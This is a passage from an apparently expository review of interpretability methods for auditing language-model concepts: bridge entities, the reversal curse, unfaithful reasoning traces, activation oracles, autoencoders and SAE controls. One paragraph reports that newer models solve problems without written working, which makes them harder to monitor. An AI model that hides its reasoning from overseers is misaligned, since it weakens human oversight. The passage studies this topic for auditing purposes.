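No training example pairs Ann with Delhi, so the network must learn this preference indirectly. The identity example gives the input "Beth" a high score for the output "Beth", and the fact about her birthplace raises its score for "Delhi". The input "Ann" also needs a high score for "Beth". Gradient descent favours solutions in which inputs share patterns of scores, so "Ann" gains the preference for Delhi too. Without the identity example, the inputs "Ann" and "Beth" have no favoured output in common, and "Ann" gets no preference between the two cities. Lin and colleagues prove, under simplifying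 assumptions, that two-step inference in this network succeeds with identity examples and fails without them.

The shortcut may also explain why more relations cause problems. If Ann's boss comes from Oslo, the word "Ann" has to make both cities more likely as answers, and it is hard to match each city to the right relation by simple addition.

Larger networks seem to form similar links. Lin and colleagues trained existing language models on further single facts, then gave them prompts with the first relation missing, such as one about the city where a novel, rather than its author, was born. The correct two-step answer became more likely even on these prompts, especially for questions the model had learned to answer. A correct answer therefore does not necessarily show that the network used a shared middle term. Dropping the first relation is an easy way to look for a shortcut, though a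 model could have both a shortcut and a working two-step route.

### Bridge entities in existing language models

There is also direct evidence that existing models use bridge entities. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "What is the official currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower?" At the last word of the question, they replaced the representation of France with one of China. The answer changed to match, in this case to the renminbi, for 85 percent of questions in Llama 3 8B and 97 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the relation, for example "currency" with "capital", worked only about 55 percent of the time.

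The researchers also examined questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts. Some bridge entities never led to a correct two-step answer, whatever the first step was. In Llama, they could detect these entities at the last word only 18 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for questions the model got right. When these entities did appear there, it was at layer 21 of 32 on average, which probably left too few layers for the second step. Copying the representation from earlier in the question to the last word usually helped most.

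Other bridge entities worked in some questions but not in others. These entities appeared in Llama's activations at the last word 60 percent of the time, but the right answer appeared there only 23 percent of the time. Feeding activations from later layers back into earlier ones worked better for these entities, which suggests the signal had arrived but was too weak.

Both patterns can occur without two unconnected representations of the bridge entity. When a model can't join two facts, an auditor should therefore check whether the middle term reached the second step before concluding that the model's concept is fragmented.

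### The reversal curse

A model that learns "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" may be unable to say who Mary Stone's husband is. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, connect it to the binding problem, an old question in cognitive science about how a brain or network combines scattered information into unified concepts. They propose that inconsistent and entangled representations cause the reversal curse.

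Identity examples address the same inconsistency. The network predicts Mary Stone's name in the first sentence and reads it in the question. If it represents her differently in the two cases, it can't store the marriage as one fact that works in both directions.

Entanglement concerns learning. Let *a* and *b* be the representations of two people, and suppose that the same layer computes both from lists of neuron outputs *α* and *β*. After one training step of size *η*, *a* changes by approximately

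Δ*a* = −*η*|*α*|² ∂*L*/∂*a* − *η*(*α* · *β*) ∂*L*/∂*b*

where *L* is the training error. The first term moves *a* in the direction that reduces the error for *a*. The second also moves it in the direction that suits *b*, by an amount that depends on how much the two lists overlap. If *α* is (1, 1, 0) and *β* is (0, 1, 1), then |*α*|² is 2 and *α* · *β* is 1, so a lesson about *b* affects *a* half as strongly as an equally large lesson about *a*. If the lists don't overlap, the second term is zero. People with similar names are likely to have overlapping lists, so learning about one Tom can disturb what the network has stored about another.

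Wang and Sun first gave every person and relation a single symbol with its own embedding, to separate the curse from the effects of names. They scored networks by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's place in the network's ranking. A network would score 1 if it always ranked the correct answer first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. Standard transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on reversed facts they hadn't seen. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported each network's best result on the test questions during training.

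They then gave each person a first name and a surname, both of which other people shared. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0 percent. Using the same embeddings for input and output made no difference.

Training the network to predict the representation of the next concept, instead of the next word, restored much of the ability. This fits the claim about inconsistency, since the network now had to predict people in the same form it used to recognise them. But performance got worse in deeper networks and when more people shared each name. A memory layer that gave each full name almost its own storage helped considerably, as the entanglement account predicts. The layer didn't help standard transformers, so Wang and Sun consider inconsistency the main obstacle and entanglement a further one.

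### Too little training, or a different route

A network might also fail because it has had too little training or has too few layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained networks on questions with two, three or four steps. With their larger set of facts, three-step questions needed 10 times as many training examples as two-step ones, and four-step questions needed 100 times as many. Most of this increase came from the number of possible combinations of relations. The networks that succeeded computed the bridge entities in successive layers, so longer chains also required more layers.

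This is a good explanation for failures on long chains. It explains the Baton result less well, because the versions with and without conversion had the same number of layers and the same training questions.

Models may not always find the middle term, or bridge entity, before the answer. In January, Liu and colleagues challenged the usual view that a model finds each bridge entity in turn and then the answer. They used Patchscopes, a method that pastes an activation into another prompt and has the model describe its content. In four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They call this layer-order inversion.

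In two-step questions, the bridge entity came at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, which is the expected order. But the answer came before the first bridge entity in 37 percent of two-step questions, 46 percent of three-step questions and 70 percent of four-step questions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers retrieve many facts related to the words in the question, and that later layers select the relevant one. For example, a question that ends with "official language" might lead early layers to retrieve "English" before the model has identified the country. In GPT-J, disturbing early activations at the end of the question affected the answer more than disturbing those at the starting entity. Llama 3, a stronger model, depended more on the starting entity.

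I think inversion, where the answer appears before the bridge entity, is a reason to doubt that the order of events proves reasoning, but it doesn't show that middle terms are unnecessary. The early answer may be a guess that the normal route later confirms. Patchscopes output from early layers is also noisy, and a common answer such as a country can appear by accident. Filtering out the least relevant output narrowed the gap in Llama's four-step questions to between 0.2 and 0.8 layers. In GPT-J, the answer came after the first bridge entity on average, whatever the number of steps.

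These studies used either models with at most 8 billion parameters or small networks trained from scratch, so they don't show how often today's largest models take each route.

### When the middle term stands for two things

Most of this evidence concerns fragmentation. Conflation could instead lead a network to a false conclusion. Suppose a network has one representation for two people called Beth. It has learned that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth ran a certain bank. If these are different Beths, the network may infer that Ann's mother ran the bank.

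None of the experiments above tests whether a network given a conflated middle term draws the false conclusion. Wang and Sun's shared names come closest, but their scores measure how well the network finds the right person, not whether it confuses her with someone who has a similar name. The driving network in the ambulance example would reach a false conclusion by applying a hand-written rule to a conflated concept, whereas in a language model both steps would be learned.

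Entity patching in its original form can't detect conflation. If the two Beths share one representation, swapping Beth-as-Ann's-mother for Beth-as-Carl's-boss leaves the answer unchanged, and the network passes. The auditor also needs Ye and colleagues' swap between different entities, with two people whom the network might confuse, and a question for which they have different correct answers:

| What replaces the bridge entity | Sound concept | Fragmentation | Conflation |
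|---|---|---|---|
| The same person from another context | answer stays | answer may be lost | answer stays |
| The other person with that name | answer changes to hers | answer may be lost | answer stays |
| Random noise | answer lost | answer lost | answer lost |

The noise control is needed because a network that went from Ann to the answer without using the middle term would also be unaffected by both swaps. If noise destroys the answer but exchanging the two Beths doesn't, the network depends on the middle term and treats the Beths as the same person, at least for that question. The auditor still has to know that there are two Beths, and as with Boghossian's Peter and his two liquids, finding this out may require information from outside the reasoner.

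## Checking intermediate states that are put into words

When a model answers "Delhi" without first writing "Beth", an auditor has to look for the middle term in its activations. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the middle term may appear in the text. Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's activations in English. Both kinds of text are much easier to read than a list of numbers, but they will mislead an auditor if the words have a different meaning for the system than for the auditor.

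### Replacing a word with its definition

A key term can change meaning partway through written reasoning, as it does in the feather argument. An auditor can check for this in the same way, by marking each use of the term, putting one definition in all those places, and seeing whether the argument still holds. If it fails under every plausible definition, it probably seemed to work only because the term changed meaning.

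Here is a simplified version of an argument from Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, meant to convince a model that oxygen is not the most abundant element in the Earth's crust:

> An element that occurs only in compounds isn't abundant. Oxygen in the crust occurs only in compounds. So oxygen isn't the most abundant element in the crust.

In the original question, "abundant" means "making up a large share of the mass". The first premise is false under this definition, because an element in a compound still has mass. The premise is true if "abundant" means "often found on its own", but then the conclusion is only that oxygen isn't the element most often found on its own, which doesn't answer the original question. Silicon, the answer the argument is supposed to support, would also rank low under the second definition, since it too occurs almost entirely in compounds.

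This is close to the test for the child with two bears, which was based on MacFarlane's account of validity. Both tests work only for someone who already knows both meanings. A language model could make the replacements, but not reliably if it conflated the same two meanings.

### Resistance to equivocation in LoFa

Shen and colleagues' argument comes from LoFa, a benchmark they published in June. It has 1,952 factual questions and about ten fallacious arguments for each, one per type of fallacy. A model first answers the question, and the test continues only if the answer is correct. The model then sees the false claim without any argument, and if it accepts the claim, the question is dropped. Otherwise the model gets up to three rounds of fallacious argument and answers the question again after each. If 100 cases pass the screening and the model ends with 30 correct answers, 10 expressions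 of uncertainty and 60 wrong answers, its resistance is 40 percent.

The table shows average resistance across the four sets of questions:

| Model | Equivocation | All ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 89% |

Equivocation was the most effective fallacy against all three Llama models. The largest model, with about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, resisted most other fallacies better but resisted equivocation hardly any better. (The paper gives the smallest model's overall average as 60 percent, but its entries average 62.)

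These results are weaker evidence about conflation than they seem. Some of the arguments openly propose a new definition, for example by telling the model to redefine abundance as structural necessity. A model that then answers "silicon" may have accepted the user's definition without confusing it with the old one. The arguments also use invented facts, and there is no comparison with arguments that use the same facts without a fallacy. The models are old, and the benchmark measures whether they give in, not whether they can find the shift in meaning.

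Writing out its reasoning seems to help a model resist fallacies. When Shen and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step on one set of questions, its resistance to most fallacies rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. The written steps can show an auditor how the model avoided the mistake only if they mean what they appear to mean.

### Traces with the wrong meaning

In natural language it is hard to establish whether every step of a long reasoning trace is correct. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces in which every word has an exact meaning. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the smallest value of

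*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the cell at (1, 4) has *g* = 1 and *h* = 1 + 1 = 2, so *f* = 3. The trace records this as "create 1 4 c1 c2". A program can replay a trace and reject it if any step refers to a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the list or breaks another rule.

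The researchers trained models on 500,000 mazes, each with a trace and a solution. They then trained others on the same mazes and solutions but swapped the traces, so that each maze came with a trace from an unrelated one. The table shows the percentage of new mazes that the models solved:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
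| No loops | Cave-like | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Same kind | not given | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Cave-like | not given | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, but they usually did as well as the models trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. Accuracy fell when a small share of the training traces were swapped, but recovered as the share approached 100 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that traces help when they are consistent, whether or not they are correct. One possible explanation is that writing any trace gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers.

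The experiment shows that a trace can improve answers without having its apparent meaning, but some traces may still have that meaning. When the model trained on correct traces solved a loop-free maze, its trace was entirely valid 97.7 percent of the time, which would be extremely unlikely if the words in the trace were unrelated to the maze.

The validity test is also very strict. On the hardest mazes in a separate experiment, only 52 percent of correct solutions had a valid trace. The A\* traces for those mazes have about 800 steps. If a model got each step right 99.9 percent of the time, independently, all 800 would be right in only 45 percent of traces. Much of the drop in validity could therefore come from occasional errors rather than from words losing their meaning. Still, the model found a correct path despite these errors, which suggests that the solution didn't depend on every step.

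Further training can weaken the connection. The researchers continued to train the models with rewards that depended only on the solutions. For the model trained on random walls and correct traces, accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56 to 89 percent, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 percent. In the loop-free model, validity stayed at about 98 percent. An auditor therefore needs to recheck the meaning of a model's traces after such training, even if the answers have improved.

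Valmeekam and colleagues also got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a language model that had already learned its words from a vast amount of ordinary text, unlike a network that has only seen mazes. They caution that its unknown earlier training makes these results harder to interpret. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues more generally that people have assumed a causal link between correct steps and correct answers because traces are readable.

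An auditor can test for that link by editing the text. In the argument about oxygen, the auditor could replace "abundant" with "making up a large share of the mass", let the model continue and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. The control is to replace the word with a close synonym, which should not change the conclusion. If the model reaches the same conclusion whatever the auditor writes, the written argument probably doesn't produce it.

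Even a trace whose words have their ordinary meaning may cover only part of the process. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A middle term that a model once had to write down may now stay in its activations.

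### Training a model to describe activations

One way to put activations into words is to train a second language model to answer questions about them. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 under the name LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained it on a wider range of tasks. Their activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, which they call the target. They train it as follows:

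1. Run the target on a text, such as a film review, and record some of its activations.
2. Give the oracle a question, such as whether the review is positive, with a placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. Add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
4. Adjust the oracle's weights to make the known correct answer more likely.

In the third step, if *h* is the oracle's own activation and *v* the recorded one, the result is

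*h* + |*h*| *v* / |*v*|

The scaling gives *v* the same length as *h*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 10), the oracle receives (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The training set had about a million examples, including questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks of predicting the words before or after the recorded activations.

Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy using models that had learned information the researchers knew but left out of the prompt. Some models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. Other models had learned facts about invented people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, oracles for three openly available models answered questions about that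 person correctly about 14 percent of the time, up from about 5 percent without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent.

These scores are good for such hard tasks but much too low for an auditor to trust a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the oracles' free-text answers in one study were too generic to check. To reduce invented content, it describes sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This removes unstable guesses, but a describer can also make the same wrong guess every time. An oracle may also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activation, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out.

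### Whether the describer is reading or guessing

A describer is itself a language model that knows many facts. If it receives an activation from a text about the United States and answers that the currency is the dollar, the target may have represented the dollar, or the describer may have recognised the country and added the currency from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used three tests to separate these possibilities. The first gives the describer's underlying model the original text instead of the activations. For Llama 3, a describer trained with LatentQA and the model given only the text both averaged 64 percent on six sets of questions about facts such as currencies and athletes' sports. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that the describer extracted anything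 from the activations beyond what was in the text.

In the second test, another network learns to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and the questions are then answered from the reconstruction. This method did as well as the trained describer on most of the question sets, so a describer could do well by recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge.

The third test gives the target and the describer different knowledge. Li and colleagues created an invented world of people, countries and foods, and trained one or both models on it. A describer that only read the target's activations should succeed when the target knows the facts and fail when it doesn't. The trained describers did almost the opposite:

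| Target trained on the invented world | Describer trained on it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 15–33% |
| No | Yes | 12–45% |

The ranges cover six kinds of fact. In the last two rows, each kind had at most ten possible answers, so guessing among them would be right at least 10 percent of the time. A linear probe scored only 18 to 38 percent on the target's activations, so they may have contained little information about the facts. But the last row is still strong evidence of guessing, because its activations came from a target that had never learned the facts.

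Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better on invented people after broader training, which suggests that such training helps an oracle rely more on the activations and less on guessing. They assigned the facts about these people at random, so a name gave no clue to someone's favourite food, and trained the oracles only on activations from the original target model, which hadn't learned those facts.

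An auditor can also swap the activations while keeping the question and the possible answers the same. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses such swaps to check that its ranking of candidate concepts depends on the source activation. If an activation about Beth is replaced with one about Dora and the description stays the same, the description is probably based on the question or the describer's own expectations.

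### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders test descriptions in a different way. In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that trains two models together. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

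1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt version and *h̄* the average activation. Always returning the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Suppose the first model always wrote "river" for activations about money and "money" for activations about rivers. The second model would learn to reverse the swap, and reconstruction would be perfect. The driving network that swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" had the same fault. The developers made such codes less likely by first training the first model on ordinary summaries and then penalising it for drifting from that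 style. But a description still doesn't have to be true to get a good reconstruction score.

Editing a description gives better evidence. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation included a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but point out that a belief, an instruction and a tendency to produce a certain output could all respond the same way.

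In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) confirm that better reconstruction need not mean better descriptions. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3 8B and tested them on questions with known answers. All the scores they tracked rose early in training. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique the model might be using on a maths problem. The researchers suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help more with reconstruction. An autoencoder could also satisfy the training objective by repeating the input text.

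They also partly remedied false claims by using another language model, for a short period at the end of training, to reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise claims that it contradicted. The descriptions became more accurate but less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward also covers only claims that can be checked against the text, so a claim about how the model is using a concept could still be wrong.

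One of their results does suggest that descriptions can add something. Qwen usually identified the native language of an essay's author more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions evidently let Qwen use a clue that it didn't use when asked directly.

Conflation may also go unnoticed because the describer usually starts as a copy of the target. If the target has one concept for weight and mass, the describer may have the same one and could describe both as "how heavy the cart is", giving an auditor no sign of the conflation. A describer with a better grasp of physics might instead supply a distinction that the target lacks. An auditor can more safely use descriptions to suggest which meanings might be involved, then swap the target's own activations and see whether its answer about the Moon changes.

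## Measuring the error rate of the check

An auditor who swaps two activations and finds no sign of conflation has learned little unless the same test finds conflation where the auditor knows it exists. The auditor needs deliberately planted ambiguities to measure how often the test misses a real one, and concepts that are certainly sound to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

### Planting ambiguities in a small model

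Linguists have long created artificial ambiguities by merging words. They replace every "banana" and every "door" in a collection of texts with "bananadoor", then test whether a program can tell which word was originally in each place. This gives them correct answers to check against without anyone labelling senses by hand. *Semi-supervised Learning for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2019) credits the idea to Hinrich Schütze. It helps to merge words that are about equally common, because if "door" accounts for 70 percent of the occurrences, a program that always answers "door" will be right 70 percent of the time. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* warns that results for merged words may not fully carry over to real ambiguity.

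Regneri and colleagues made "structalade" in the same way, but trained networks from scratch on the altered texts. Each network took 25 to 40 minutes to train on one graphics card, so an auditor could train many. In some texts they replaced only half the occurrences, so both "structalade" and "marmelade" appeared. This could also cause fragmentation, because the same meaning appears under two spellings.

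The networks distinguished the senses of "structalade", but not the two fruits in "papango". The researchers measured this by changing the ending of "This is another structalade, like the other one" to "like the other marmelade" and checking whether the final activation moved towards that of "This is another marmelade, like the other one". The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the word "marmelade" could shift the activation just by appearing in the sentence, and the activation for "papango" may start so close to that for "mango" that it can't move much closer. The researchers also raise the second possibility.

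A merged word makes the input ambiguous, but the network may still keep the meanings apart. To plant a conflation, the auditor has to make sure that it doesn't. One way would be to take made-up facts about Beth Adams, who is Ann's mother, and Beth Brown, who ran a bank, and call both women "Beth" throughout the training texts. If the network then answers that Ann's mother ran the bank, it has conflated them. A second network, trained on the full names, provides the matching case without the conflation. The auditor can run the same swaps on many such pairs and count the misses and false alarms.

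### Synthetic activations with known concepts

Researchers can test SAEs on made-up activations instead of a network's. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this on a large scale, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Its program selects which concepts are present, gives each a strength and adds up their directions. About 34 concepts are present at a time. Two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is, and "dog" excludes "bird". Concepts are also weakly correlated. These conditions produce absorption and hedging.

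The researchers trained SAEs of five designs with 4,096 features each, so at least three quarters of the concepts couldn't have a feature of their own. They did this because real networks probably also have more concepts than any dictionary has features. They then scored each feature as a detector of the concept whose direction it matched best. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the dictionaries lost. The comparison slightly favours the probes, which had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each concept. On the other hand, concepts that no feature matched don't lower the SAE's score.

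An SAE could reconstruct activations well but recover the concepts poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores. When the researchers represented the concepts in fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstruction improved while their F1 scores fell, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between directions.

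Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails on this benchmark is unlikely to work on a language model, because the benchmark guarantees that every concept is a direction. Failure is therefore a good reason to distrust a design, but it is weaker evidence of how badly the design would do on a real network, since nobody knows how many concepts such a network has or how strongly they correlate. Success is even weaker evidence that a design would work on a real network, which may contain structure that the benchmark leaves out. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test the metrics themselves, and its SAEs include some with random weights and a perfect one that returns the true concepts.

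### Controls

Planted faults measure what a test misses. Controls show whether it would give the same result when there was nothing to find.

| Control | False result it exposes |
|---|---|
| Random features | Crediting an SAE with a score that an untrained dictionary would also get |
| Shuffled labels | Crediting the activations with something the probe learned by itself |
| Untrained network | Crediting training with structure that was already in the text |
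| Same sense, different context | Mistaking a change of context for a change of meaning |

Random features can do surprisingly well, as the near-perfect specificity of a random dictionary on PS-Eval suggested. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values. When a probe could use five features, these SAEs trailed fully trained ones by only 3 to 8 percent. The same paper found that, on synthetic data, three of four designs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. Agreement between training runs also needs to be compared with the level for random dictionaries. In *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, the reconstruction of SAEs trained with limited computing power seemed to have stopped improving, but the similarity of their features across runs stayed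 within 1.5 percent of that level.

The standard method for shuffled labels comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones.

A stricter version of the control shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels among activations at the same position in the text, because a probe might have predicted success from position alone. The real probes still beat this control by 0.284 on average in Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor of "bank" could similarly shuffle the sense labels within each topic. If nearly all financial texts use one sense, shuffling changes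 few of their labels and the control scores almost as well as the real probe, so the topic alone could explain the result.

Interpreting the difference takes several shuffles, because a single shuffle doesn't show how much the control scores vary. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares scores with both the average and the spread of the controls. If the controls average 0.50, a score of 0.60 is five standard deviations above that average when the standard deviation is 0.02, but only one when it is 0.10.

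Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the trained and random networks scored about the same on automated interpretation. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word appeared. However, features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A feature that responds cleanly to "bank" may therefore reflect only the word's spelling, rather than anything the network learned.

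*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper shows that a probe can similarly predict the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights. A probe's result on the real network can therefore be compared with its results on randomised versions, and 20 of these can be enough. If the real network beats them all, the *p*-value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

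Scott and colleagues' swaps did not include pairs with the same sense in different contexts. An auditor can also use such pairs to set a test's threshold. If the auditor measures 100 of them and sets the threshold so that ten exceed it, the false-alarm rate is about 10 percent, at least for pairs of that kind. Applying the same threshold to planted ambiguities then gives the rate at which the test catches them.

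### How many alarms are right

Suppose a test catches 80 percent of ambiguous concepts and raises false alarms for 10 percent of sound ones. If 5 percent of a network's concepts are ambiguous, the results for 1,000 concepts would on average be:

| | Ambiguous | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, are right. With *r* for the share of ambiguous concepts, *s* for the share of these that the test catches and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

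*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

On a benchmark where half the concepts are ambiguous, 89 percent of the same test's alarms would be correct, compared with 30 percent in the original example. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 percent in the original example would raise that share to 81 percent, so the auditor gains more from good controls than from catching the last few ambiguities. Running a second test with the original error rates on the 135 flagged concepts would raise the share to 77 percent, but the two tests together would catch only 64 percent of the ambiguities. Both figures assume that the tests make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if they use the same activations.

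The 80 percent figure is an estimate. If it comes from catching 40 of 50 planted ambiguities, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 66 to 90 percent.

### Decoy features

The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are wrong, about 70 percent in the example above. It matters a great deal for SAEs because they have thousands of features to test. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 32,768 irrelevant features would produce over 1,600 alarms. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tried to limit the false discovery rate by giving each feature a decoy, called a knockoff.

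A decoy should behave like the original but contain no extra information about the property of interest, in this case whether a film review is positive. For a single feature *x* with mean 0 and variance 1, one possible decoy is

0.6*x* + 0.8*u*

where *u* is fresh random noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoy's variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the same as the original's. With many features, the full formula also gives each decoy the original's correlations with all the other features. It never uses the sentiment labels.

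Enkhbayar then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from the features and decoys together, and calculated for each feature

*W* = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its decoy|

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features with *W* at or below −*t* is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have *W* at or above *t*. The method keeps the features above the smallest *t* for which

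(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

In Pythia 70M, this threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features tested passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

"Real" here means that a feature helps to predict sentiment even when the classifier has the other features. A feature that responds to both insults and cheese could pass, so passing doesn't show that a feature has one meaning. It also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. The remaining 75 percent may still include meaningful features, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing them as noise or spurious correlations. A perfect feature for French would probably fail a test about sentiment, and the method limits false discoveries but not the number of real features it misses.

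The 10 percent limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10 percent of these 129 features could be false. The limit also assumes that the decoys have the same distribution as the features. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a bell curve, whereas SAE features are often exactly zero, so the guarantee is approximate at best. The study tested only the 512 most active features, which leaves out the rare ones.

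### No failures in 300 contexts

Suppose an auditor checks a concept in 300 independently sampled contexts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. When *n* contexts produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 contexts.

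The contexts have to be independent. If 300 sentences come from ten articles, and sentences from the same article always succeed or fail together, they count as only ten contexts and the limit rises from 1 to 26 percent. The auditor must also recognise failures. If the check detects only 80 percent of them, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.2 percent.

Above all, the limit applies only to contexts like those sampled. Testing 300 questions about carts on Earth doesn't measure the error rate for carts on the Moon. Even if one in every 100,000 possible questions were about carts on the Moon, a random sample of 300 would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including one. A system that answers a million questions a day would receive about ten of them daily. The auditor can deliberately write questions about rare contexts and calculate a separate limit for each kind, but must first think of the kind.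 In a system as small as the car with two named concepts, one can count every possible shortcut instead of sampling, but nobody can do this for a language model.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose looking for guarantees that would also cover contexts nobody sampled. They borrow from renormalisation, a physics framework for replacing a system's fine details with a coarser description that still predicts what people can measure. They want to guarantee that, for a given coarse description, no change in the discarded details can alter a chosen output by more than a small amount ε.

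Suppose a network's score for "yes" is the sum of one main feature and 100 minor ones, each of which can change the score by at most 0.001. An auditor who ignores the minor features can be wrong about the score by at most 0.1 in any context, however rare. If the main feature alone puts the score more than 0.1 above the threshold for "yes", the minor ones can't reverse the decision.

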